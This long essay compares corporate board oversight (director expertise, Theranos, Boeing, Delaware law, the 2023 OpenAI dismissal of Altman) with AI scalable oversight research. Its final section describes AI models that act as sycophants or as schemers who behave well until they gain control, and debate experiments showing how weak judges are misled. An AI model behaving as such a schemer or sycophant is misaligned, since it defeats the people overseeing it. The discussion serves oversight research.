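Keeping the same directors indefinitely doesn't solve the problem, though. *Zombie Board* (2018) finds that a company's value at first rises with the time its directors have served and later falls, which it attributes to the harm from entrenchment eventually outweighing the benefit of learning on the job. Once a chief executive has stayed for fifteen years, every director has either joined under that executive or served even longer. At a company whose founder has always been chief executive, every later recruit to the board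 is co-opted by this definition, though it matters a great deal who chose them.

### Directors who know the industry

Citigroup had no independent director with extensive experience in banking and finance before the financial crisis, according to a newspaper report cited in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015). Wang and his colleagues asked whether such experience makes a difference. An expert might catch more problems because they understand the business better, but they might also have friends among the managers or sympathise with them too readily.

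One study covered 445 companies in the S&P 500 between 2000 and 2007, excluding banks and utilities. The researchers counted independent directors as experts if they had been directors or executives at another company in the same broad industry, and about a quarter qualified. To detect managers who were manipulating reported profits, the researchers looked for unusually large accounting adjustments that a company's circumstances didn't explain.

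Companies with more industry experts on the audit committee made smaller adjustments of this kind. Replacing one non-expert on a four-person committee with an industry expert was associated with an adjustment smaller by about 0.8 percent of the company's assets, when the average adjustment was 5 percent. In the same analysis, the committee's share of accounting and finance specialists made no detectable difference. Industry experts elsewhere on the board had no clear effect on the accounts, which suggests that a director's knowledge helps only if the director works on the matter.

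The effect was concentrated where managers had a larger information advantage over outsiders. This fits with Duchin and colleagues' result. A knowledgeable outsider may do good where the facts are hard to get, even though an ordinary one may do harm there. But the two studies measure different outcomes, and Wang and colleagues could not assign experts to companies at random. They tried to correct for this by using the number of similar but non-competing companies nearby, which affects how many suitable candidates live in the area.

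Experience also helped more when it was recent, when it was gained as an executive, and when companies in the industry were similar. A former cement executive knows a lot about other cement companies, but it is less clear how much someone who left an AI lab five years ago knows about current models.

More monitoring can weaken a board's advice. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, found that when most independent directors sat on at least two of the board's three main committees, directors monitored better but gave weaker strategic advice. This is roughly what Adams and Ferreira's theory of friendly boards predicts. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2015), in *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity*, found that committees' share of board activity rose from 36 to 47 percent after Sarbanes-Oxley, with no apparent gain in company value.

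### Risk officers with real standing

Directors can rely on someone inside the company whose job is to judge risks, instead of learning to do it themselves. The best evidence comes from banks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 listed American banks that together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

Each bank received a score for how much standing its chief risk officer had and how well its board oversaw risk. The score reflects whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best-paid people at the bank, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflects whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

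Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and smaller losses on their worst days in the stock market during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have smaller worst-day losses in the next.

By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one was not enough to protect a bank. Over the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases. In more than two-thirds of cases, no independent director on the committee responsible for risk had any experience in the financial industry.

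Cautious banks may have both taken fewer risks and given their risk officers more power, in which case the officers may have changed little. Some evidence suggests this. Banks that suffered badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than others over the following decade, though one might have expected them to learn from the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that shifts in a bank's appetite for risk can't explain the whole result, but they acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

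### Theranos

Averages across hundreds of companies show little about how a board fails when its directors don't understand the product. The blood-testing company Theranos is a well-known example of such a failure. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003 and claimed that it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Its own machine could handle only a few of these tests, and the company ran most tests on other manufacturers' equipment.

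Theranos's board at various times included George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former secretaries of state, the former defence secretary William Perry and the retired general James Mattis. It also included a former heart surgeon, Bill Frist, but nobody who had made a career in laboratory testing. The directors' fame reassured investors, who put in more than $700 million.

The board had once come close to removing Holmes. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the company in 2015, tells the story in *Bad Blood* (2018). In 2008 two senior employees warned a director that the company's revenue forecasts were unrealistic. The directors needed no scientific training to see the problem, and they decided to replace Holmes as chief executive. She talked them out of it in a meeting of about two hours, and the two employees soon lost their jobs.

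The board had less power to act after a change to the share structure at the end of 2013 gave Holmes more than 99 percent of the votes. In 2014 Shultz's grandson Tyler, who worked in the laboratory, told him that the technology didn't work as claimed, but Shultz believed Holmes.

A board with more scientists would probably have asked better questions. But the directors could have sent blood samples from the same patients to Theranos and to an ordinary laboratory and compared the results. Someone would have had to insist on the comparison, and Holmes would have had to allow it or explain why not.

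### Boeing

Boeing's board failed in a different way. Its chief executive was an aerospace engineer, and the company employed some of the world's leading experts on aircraft safety. The 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply upwards. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

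Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and the Delaware Court of Chancery described the board's conduct in a 2021 ruling, *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. At that stage the court had to take the shareholders' account as true. According to them, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee, which handled risk, concentrated on financial risk. Safety was not a regular item at board meetings, and management decided when to tell the board about it. Employees had no channel for bringing safety complaints to the directors.

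Boeing's board did not hold a call to discuss the first 737 MAX crash until more than three weeks later, and directors could choose whether to join. They accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The board set up a committee to look into safety only after the second crash, when regulators had grounded the aircraft.

The directors could have asked for a regular report from the engineers responsible for safety, and asked why the aircraft relied on one sensor, without understanding flight-control software. They might still have received a reassuring answer, but they never set up a routine that would have led them to ask.

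### What the law asks of directors

Delaware courts have developed a duty that fits such cases. It is named after *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up such a system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore the problems reported through it.

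Shareholders rarely win these claims, because they must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just that they were careless or wrong. For years courts dismissed nearly all such claims at an early stage.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad test results. Managers had received several such results, but the board minutes showed no sign that the directors had heard about them. The company replied that it followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the case go ahead, because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream and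 the directors therefore had to make an effort to monitor it themselves.

In the Boeing case, the court applied the same reasoning to aircraft. It allowed the claim on both grounds, because the board had no system for monitoring safety and had treated the first crash largely as a publicity problem. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. It also protects them when they rely in good faith on outside advisers, but only if they reasonably believe the subject is within the adviser's expertise and the company chose the adviser with reasonable care. As the statute is worded, neither condition applies to the company's own officers.

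The legal protection for directors who rely on reports and experts has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of a company after a two-hour meeting in which the chief executive spoke for about 20 minutes and gave them no written analysis of the price. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, and held that they couldn't claim to have relied on a report when the chief executive had barely studied the terms. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the court added that a director who relies on an expert can still be liable if the expert missed something so obvious that the director was grossly negligent to ignore it. But since 1986, companies have been able to exempt directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, and most large ones do.

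So the law requires rather little of directors who don't understand what they hear. They must try to set up a way for serious problems to reach them, pay attention to it and respond to clear warnings. They must not pretend to rely on advice that they know is worthless. They don't have to master the subject or reach the right answer. If a director asks whether a model is safe and honestly believes a qualified officer's confident but mistaken answer, the director has almost certainly met the legal standard. The law deals with part of the information gap but does little about the capability gap.

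Courts can expect more of directors with relevant expertise. In *Emerging Communications* (2004), the Delaware Court of Chancery held a director liable for supporting an unfair share price, partly because his financial expertise gave him good reason to know it was unfair.

### From banks and aircraft to AI labs

For an AI lab, the least certain legal question is whether directors can be liable for safety failures that break no law. Blue Bell and Boeing both operated under detailed safety regulation. When shareholders sued Citigroup's directors over mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery rejected the claim in 2009 because misjudging a business risk is different from overlooking illegal conduct.

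SolarWinds, a software company, is a closer comparison. Hackers broke into it and used its products to reach thousands of its customers. Shareholders sued, complaining that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. In 2022 the Court of Chancery agreed that cybersecurity was critical to the company but dismissed the case, because the directors had assigned the subject to committees, the company had broken no specific cybersecurity law, and a poor oversight system was not evidence of bad faith. A lab's directors would probably have a similar defence for harms that no statute covers. That defence will weaken as governments pass more rules on AI safety.

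Some of the statistical findings apply to AI labs better than others. The minutes from Israel, the work on co-option and the study of risk officers all concern relationships between people: who proposes, who appoints whom, and whose pay and rank allow them to object. These relationships don't depend on what the company sells. The chief executive of an AI lab probably has at least as much influence over the board's agenda as the head of an Israeli state company.

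The effects measured in these studies may not carry over to AI labs, where there is far less to measure. Researchers could judge banks by thousands of loans and daily share prices, and accounting has agreed rules that help people spot manipulation. A lab's shares often don't trade, and there is no settled standard for what a safe model looks like. An industry expert on an audit committee knows what normal accounts look like, but an expert on a lab's safety committee may be seeing a kind of behaviour that nobody has seen before.

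Banks and aircraft makers also had decades of failures to learn from, and regulators who could demand changes after each one. Boeing's board created a safety committee only after the second crash. A lab's directors can create one before a disaster, and they already have enough evidence to see why Boeing's should have existed earlier.

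## What happened when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were losing their seats. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, later sued the company, and several of the people involved in the dispute testified under oath. Outsiders therefore know much more about it than about most boardroom fights.

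### A board that nobody could vote out

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board still controlled both.

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman; president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University. They held no shares in OpenAI, according to the company's announcement on the day of the dismissal (OpenAI, 2023).

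Investors had no seats, although Microsoft alone had pledged $13 billion. At an ordinary company, angry shareholders can elect new directors. A nonprofit has no owners, and OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, so on paper this board was in a stronger position than most. A majority could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could vote the directors out. (OpenAI adopted a different structure in October 2025.)

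Governance scholars at the business school INSEAD argue in *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* (INSEAD Knowledge) that the board was badly constructed and that whoever chose the directors, probably the founders, had set them up to fail. Three members had left earlier, and the board seemed unable to replace them. It lacked people with enough corporate experience to manage the relationship with Microsoft. The founders on the board were drifting apart, and the board was supposed to supervise them. The scholars think good directors in that position refuse to take sides and make the founders either reunite or leave the board.

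The INSEAD scholars also say that the independent directors had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit and ended up with a much stranger organization. That is true of McCauley, who joined in 2018, but not of Toner, who joined in 2021, when the for-profit subsidiary was already two years old. The scholars would have preferred a separate board for the subsidiary, with its own mission. They wrote soon after the crisis and warned that it was too early for a detailed analysis, but the weaknesses they found in the board's membership were visible before anyone testified.

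### What the directors say Altman kept from them

In the best-known complaint, Toner says that nobody told the board in advance about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and that she learned of it on Twitter. According to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) report from the trial, she testified that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

Taken alone, this is weak evidence of deceit. An anonymous defender of Altman pointed out that programmers could already use the underlying model. The AI critic Marcus recounts and rejects this argument in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. Hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to become so popular, so management may have thought it too minor to mention to the board. Toner herself told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the episode shows how fast these companies make decisions under competitive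 pressure. But the episode also suggests that OpenAI had no working rule about which releases the directors should hear about beforehand.

Toner also says Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI has said that he had no financial interest in the fund. The directors would still have needed to know that he owned it, because they were responsible for judging his conflicts of interest.

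The allegations about safety approvals are more serious because they include a false statement as well as a failure to inform the board. According to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation for the *New Yorker*, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026).

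On another occasion, an employee stopped McCauley as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had just spent hours briefing the board without mentioning it. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi quotes this passage of the investigation at length and judges the investigation's account of the board's dispute consistent with his own earlier reporting.

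McCauley described the cumulative effect of such incidents in a recorded deposition covered by the local news site Piedmont Exedra. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's structure when she joined, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She described repeated crises that she attributed to Altman's behaviour, and reports that others were copying his dishonesty.

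Altman rejects this account. He told the court in May 2026 that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The strongest evidence against him is probably his statement about the safety approval, because Toner reportedly checked it against a document, though the public has not seen that document.

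### Sutskever's memos

Toner testified that the move against Altman started when Sutskever approached her with his own concerns. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he wrote up his evidence in a 52-page document, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In the document, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

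The *New Yorker* investigation counts about 70 pages, drawn from personnel files and messages on Slack, the company's chat system. That figure covers both Altman and Brockman, which may explain the difference. Sutskever was afraid of Altman and sent the material in messages that would disappear after the directors read them.

Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. She and Sutskever had discussed removing Altman for a long time. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever supplied the documents behind the decision, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports that Murati complained in her testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite.

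The memos were written in 2023, when Sutskever and Murati were senior executives whose careers depended on OpenAI. Both later founded competing AI companies, which gave them a reason to speak badly of Altman by 2026 but can't explain the earlier memos. A greater weakness in the evidence is that the directors had heard mainly from Altman's critics, and nobody had put the allegations to him and recorded his answers.

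### Five days in November

The four directors dismissed Altman over a video call. Brockman, who chaired the board, was not on the call, and they removed him as chairman the same day. They announced, without giving an example, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job.

Over the weekend, the company told staff that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communications, and not to malfeasance or its financial, business, safety or security practices, according to a message quoted in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023). The company had ruled out most of the reasons that employees might have found convincing and offered them little instead.

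Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco and spent more than twelve hours a day on the phone. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup". In one call, the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call told the *New Yorker* that he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine he did not remember this.

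By Sunday, Murati was working to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that she held the job for two days and Shear for another two. Late that evening, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at the company. On Monday, about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, Fortune (2023) reported. The number of signatures later passed 750, nearly the whole staff.

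Sutskever also signed the letter, and he testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. The board had also discussed merging with Anthropic and putting Dario Amodei in charge of both companies (Sun, 2025, *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*), but neither happened.

On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. As concessions to the old board, Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and the new directors commissioned an outside review.

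### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the board expressed full confidence in Altman and restored his board seat, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings.

That summary partly supports each side. WilmerHale found that the old board had described its reasons accurately in its public statement and had acted within its broad discretion. Taylor told reporters that the review also found the board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop (2024). But the lawyers criticised the directors for acting hastily, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They concluded that his conduct had not made removal necessary, which is only a modest finding in his favour because a board may dismiss a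 chief executive even when it doesn't have to.

The most contested finding is that the removal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. Taylor and Summers relied on it in an article for *The Economist* answering Toner's public criticism. Marcus objected that the old board had never claimed to act on an immediate safety problem; its stated reason was the chief executive's lack of candour.

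The two accounts are compatible on this point, because directors can have no particular worry about current products and still believe that they would not hear about a dangerous one. Toner says that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so it could not tell how well they worked. If she is right, the board could no longer find out whether it should be worried, which is a safety problem even if the lawyers were right to describe it as a problem of trust.

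The review itself is also disputed. Taylor and Summers got their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI has never published a full report. Altman told the *New Yorker* that he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the magazine that continuing doubts might require another investigation. Zvi concludes from the reporting that the inquiry was mostly a search for possible crimes. OpenAI's summary describes a wider inquiry into management and governance, and nobody outside the company can tell which description is fairer without the underlying findings.

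### What the trial left open

Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning their charitable mission. The trial in the spring of 2026 produced three weeks of public testimony but no ruling on those accusations. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that a nine-member jury took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and did not consider the merits. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

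No court has decided whether Altman misled his board. Some of the testimony is also weaker than it sounds. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman had done this with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023. They were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume that their version of the facts was true.

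### Which gap was it?

A lack of technical knowledge explains very little of this. Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman, was one of the most respected AI researchers in the world. The other directors did not need to understand how a model works to notice that a safety panel had not approved what Altman said it had. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, Toner describes as "totally false" a rumour from the time that a technical breakthrough called Q* had frightened the board.

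At the trial, a lawyer for Microsoft raised the same question when he challenged Schizer for knowing nothing about AI. Schizer answered that he did not need to know about AI to say what a nonprofit's board is responsible for. The INSEAD scholars may still be right that no six people can decide how fast AI should advance. But the directors were not trying to decide that in November 2023, so the episode is poor evidence about the technical capability gap between directors and a chief executive.

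Altman was much better than the directors at judging how employees and Microsoft would react. WilmerHale found that the directors expected their decision to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Laurie Yoler, an investor who has sat on more than 25 boards, told MacLellan that boards need members who know how to deal with large partners and staff disputes, and that this doesn't require expertise in the technology. OpenAI's board had too little of that experience, and adding a director with a doctorate in machine learning would not have supplied it.

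The directors complained of an information gap, and the gap was real. They closed part of it, but more by luck and persistence than by any system. Toner happened to ask for a document, and an employee happened to catch McCauley on her way out. The two executives who knew most were frightened or ambivalent, and about a year passed between the launch of ChatGPT and the vote. People in such positions may still be reluctant to talk. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

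By November the directors knew enough to lose confidence in Altman, but they had not gathered evidence in a form that would persuade anyone else. A formal inquiry would have tested what Sutskever and Murati told the directors and produced findings they could show the staff.

The directors ultimately lost because they had, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, complete formal authority over who ran OpenAI but very little real authority. WilmerHale confirmed that the dismissal was within the board's powers. The directors gave way because nearly everyone who could build the company's models was ready to leave, not because shareholders outvoted them or a judge overruled them.

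By the standard of meaningful oversight, the board detected a problem late and challenged it badly. It then used its strongest remedy, removing the chief executive, but the removal lasted less than a week.

### Powerless or unprepared?

Many people took the episode as proof that a board can't control the head of an AI lab. Others blamed the way this board handled the removal. Jo-Ellen Pozner, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan during the crisis that the directors may have made the right decision and undermined their own goals by carrying it out poorly.

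The second view has a lot of merit. The board could have had two or three documented examples ready on Friday afternoon. Instead, staff heard an accusation without details from four directors, only one of whom worked at the company, while Altman and Brockman were on the phone giving their side. The directors also had no dependable successor. They announced their "utmost confidence" in Murati, but within two days she was trying to reinstate Altman, whom she had helped to remove. As Hermalin and Weisbach's theory would predict, this strengthened Altman's bargaining position, because the board no longer had a replacement whom the staff would accept. Microsoft and the other investors also had no warning.

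The directors had reasons for some of this. Toner has said they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he learned of the plan. They had four of the six votes, so he needed to win over only one of the four to end their majority. Publishing examples might also have exposed Murati and Sutskever as the sources. Secrecy before the vote was therefore sensible, but that doesn't explain why the board still gave no reasons afterwards. By Saturday, Altman knew everything that secrecy could have hidden from him, apart from the names of some witnesses.

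It is harder to say whether better preparation would have changed the result. Microsoft could offer every OpenAI employee a job regardless of what the board published, and it supplied the company's computing power. Employees also had money at stake, because investors had been planning to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. A careful statement of the board's reasons would not have removed these incentives, but it might have persuaded some employees not to sign the letter threatening to resign. The board could have resisted a threat from 300 people much more easily than one from 700. It could have made its case over the weekend, before Microsoft made its offer on Sunday night and the letter followed on Monday.

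The directors could also have refused to give in. Toner had said that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission, and the remark badly hurt her standing with the staff. Marcus defends it by separating what the directors wanted from what their duty might require in the worst case. The directors saw no immediate danger that would justify ending the company, so they settled. They might have held out longer if they had been blocking the release of a model they believed to be dangerous.

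The board might not have achieved much by holding out, though. If the employees had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued similar work under a company whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. The board would have kept legal control of an organisation with hardly any staff. Pozner raised a similar worry when she said the nonprofit might lose its influence over where AI was heading because of the dismissal. Any lab's board would face the same problem if its researchers could leave together for a rival with enough computing power. Careful preparation can reduce the problem only if the board persuades enough of them to stay.

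One case can't show how much of the board's defeat came from poor preparation and how much from Microsoft's offer. It doesn't prove that boards are powerless, because this board skipped most of the steps that might have made its decision last. But even a competent board would have won only if several hundred employees had accepted a new chief executive despite some loss to themselves. Before dismissing Altman, the directors needed to find a candidate whom the senior researchers were willing to work for.

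## Do methods for overseeing stronger AI work on executives?

OpenAI's directors mainly lacked information and power. Researchers who worry about future AI systems have focused instead on how people could supervise a machine that is better at the work than they are. One of their best-known explanations of the problem is a story about hiring a chief executive.

### The eight-year-old's company

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, told the story in a September 2021 guest post on Karnofsky's blog. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire an adult to run the company, invest the money and make the decisions a parent would, such as choosing a school. The child can't see CVs or check references, and has to rely on an interview or work trial that the child designs.

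Many people apply because the child is so rich. Some are what Cotra calls saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of an instruction. The rest are schemers, who want the company for themselves and will behave well until they have it.

The child could ask the candidates to explain their plans, but can't tell a good plan from one that only sounds good. Hiring the candidate who makes the same decisions as the child would probably ruin the company, since an eight-year-old doesn't know how to run one. A schemer could also imitate the child until the trial ended. The child could instead let several candidates run the company for a while and keep the one with the best results. Sycophants and schemers could pass that test too, because both have an incentive to produce results the child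 likes.

In Cotra's analogy, the child stands for a person training a powerful AI model, and the hiring process stands for the training, which in effect searches through many possible models for one that scores well. Trainers judge a model mainly by its behaviour because they understand little of its inner workings. A saint, a sycophant and a schemer could all earn the same score, so trainers can't tell from a good test result why the model behaved well. Cotra said the analogy was imperfect and that opinions about the danger range widely, from optimists who expect training to find saints fairly easily to pessimists who expect schemers.

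A board is much better off than the child, because Cotra deliberately left out most of the information an employer would normally have. Directors can check a candidate's record, call former colleagues and pay for advice. But they still rely on versions of the child's three tests when they listen to a strategy, prefer people who think as they do, and watch the results. The sycophant is probably a more common danger than the schemer. An executive with no hidden plan may learn that directors like rising revenue and reassuring safety summaries, and provide both. If the founder has always run the lab, the board may never have interviewed anyone for the job.

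### Does a smarter agent cost more?

The economist Robin Hanson used the example of a slightly older child to argue for more optimism. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described ways automated systems might stop serving people, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs. Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear doesn't fit what economists have learned about agents who fail their principals. Economists usually measure the damage in "agency rents", the extra an agent can earn because the principal and rival agents can't see everything the agent knows and does.

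Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* quotes Hanson's example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. Hanson thought it "far from obvious" that the child would do worse on average with a smarter agent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an ordinary manager produces 100 and keeps 10 in rents, while a brilliant one produces 200 and keeps 40. The rents quadruple, but the owner's share rises from 90 to 160.

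Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the same economic literature and concluded that its findings don't transfer easily to AI. Economists' models rarely include an agent more intelligent than the principal, and their results depend heavily on the exact assumptions. Agency rents are also too narrow a measure, because the disasters that worry people involve more than an overpaid agent. One reader reported searching the reviews Hanson had cited and finding no model with a perfectly rational agent and a less rational principal.

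For a lab's everyday business, Hanson is probably right that a board gains from a more capable executive even if it can't follow everything the executive does. That conclusion is much less certain when rare disasters are possible. If the brilliant manager in the example creates a one percent chance of losing 10,000, which the ordinary manager would avoid, the owner can expect only 60 and should hire the ordinary manager.

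Some AI researchers now want to borrow more from economics, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues for doing so wherever AI agents hide information or pursue their own goals. Boards could also borrow from AI research, because AI researchers have run experiments with weak supervisors that economists mostly haven't.

### Debate

Scalable oversight is research on how a weaker supervisor can reliably judge the work of a stronger AI system. Its best-studied method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). (Amodei now runs Anthropic.) Two equally capable AI systems answer the same question and take turns arguing, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

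In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that a faster passport service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of these points, but can assess each one once a system raises it. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and his colleagues said that only experiments could show where this is true.

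"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each picture. Its accuracy rose from 59 to 89 percent when two opposing systems chose those pixels.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with human judges, who answered questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The AI debaters could read the stories, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. Each question had two possible answers, and the judges chose correctly 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent of the time after a debate. When they instead questioned a single AI adviser, which was assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time, they chose correctly 78 percent of the time.

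Researchers call the version with one adviser consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes in a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which helps explain why consultancy is weak. Khan and colleagues also used AI judges to test the effect of making the AI systems more persuasive. More persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent. This is the most encouraging result for a board with a very eloquent chief executive, provided that an equally eloquent person argues against them.

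### Debate without hidden facts

The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment had less information than the debaters because they couldn't read the story. A gap in capability is harder to close than a gap in information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also tested debate on tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judges to quote. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task, but debate didn't improve on judges working alone by enough for the researchers to count the result as strong evidence for the method.

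*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps a weaker judge. A strong AI model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a second copy criticised the answer, and a weaker model that could see all the material judged it. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less when a critic was present, summarising the critic's opinion instead. Five pairs are too few to prove a rule, but the result suggests that a board's critic has to judge the matter better than the directors do, though not as well as the chief executive.

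*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the experiment closest to a boardroom. In it, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. Claude Opus 4.5, a far better-informed AI model, argued either both sides or only one. The researchers recruited about as many people with a mistaken general belief about the subject as with a correct one. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after a debate, and fell from 51 to 49 percent after a conversation in which the model argued only one side.

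Debate helped, but participants were still wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Weaker AI models gained much less from debate than people did, and some became less accurate, so Elasky and colleagues' findings about AI judges may not hold for directors.

### How a judge goes wrong

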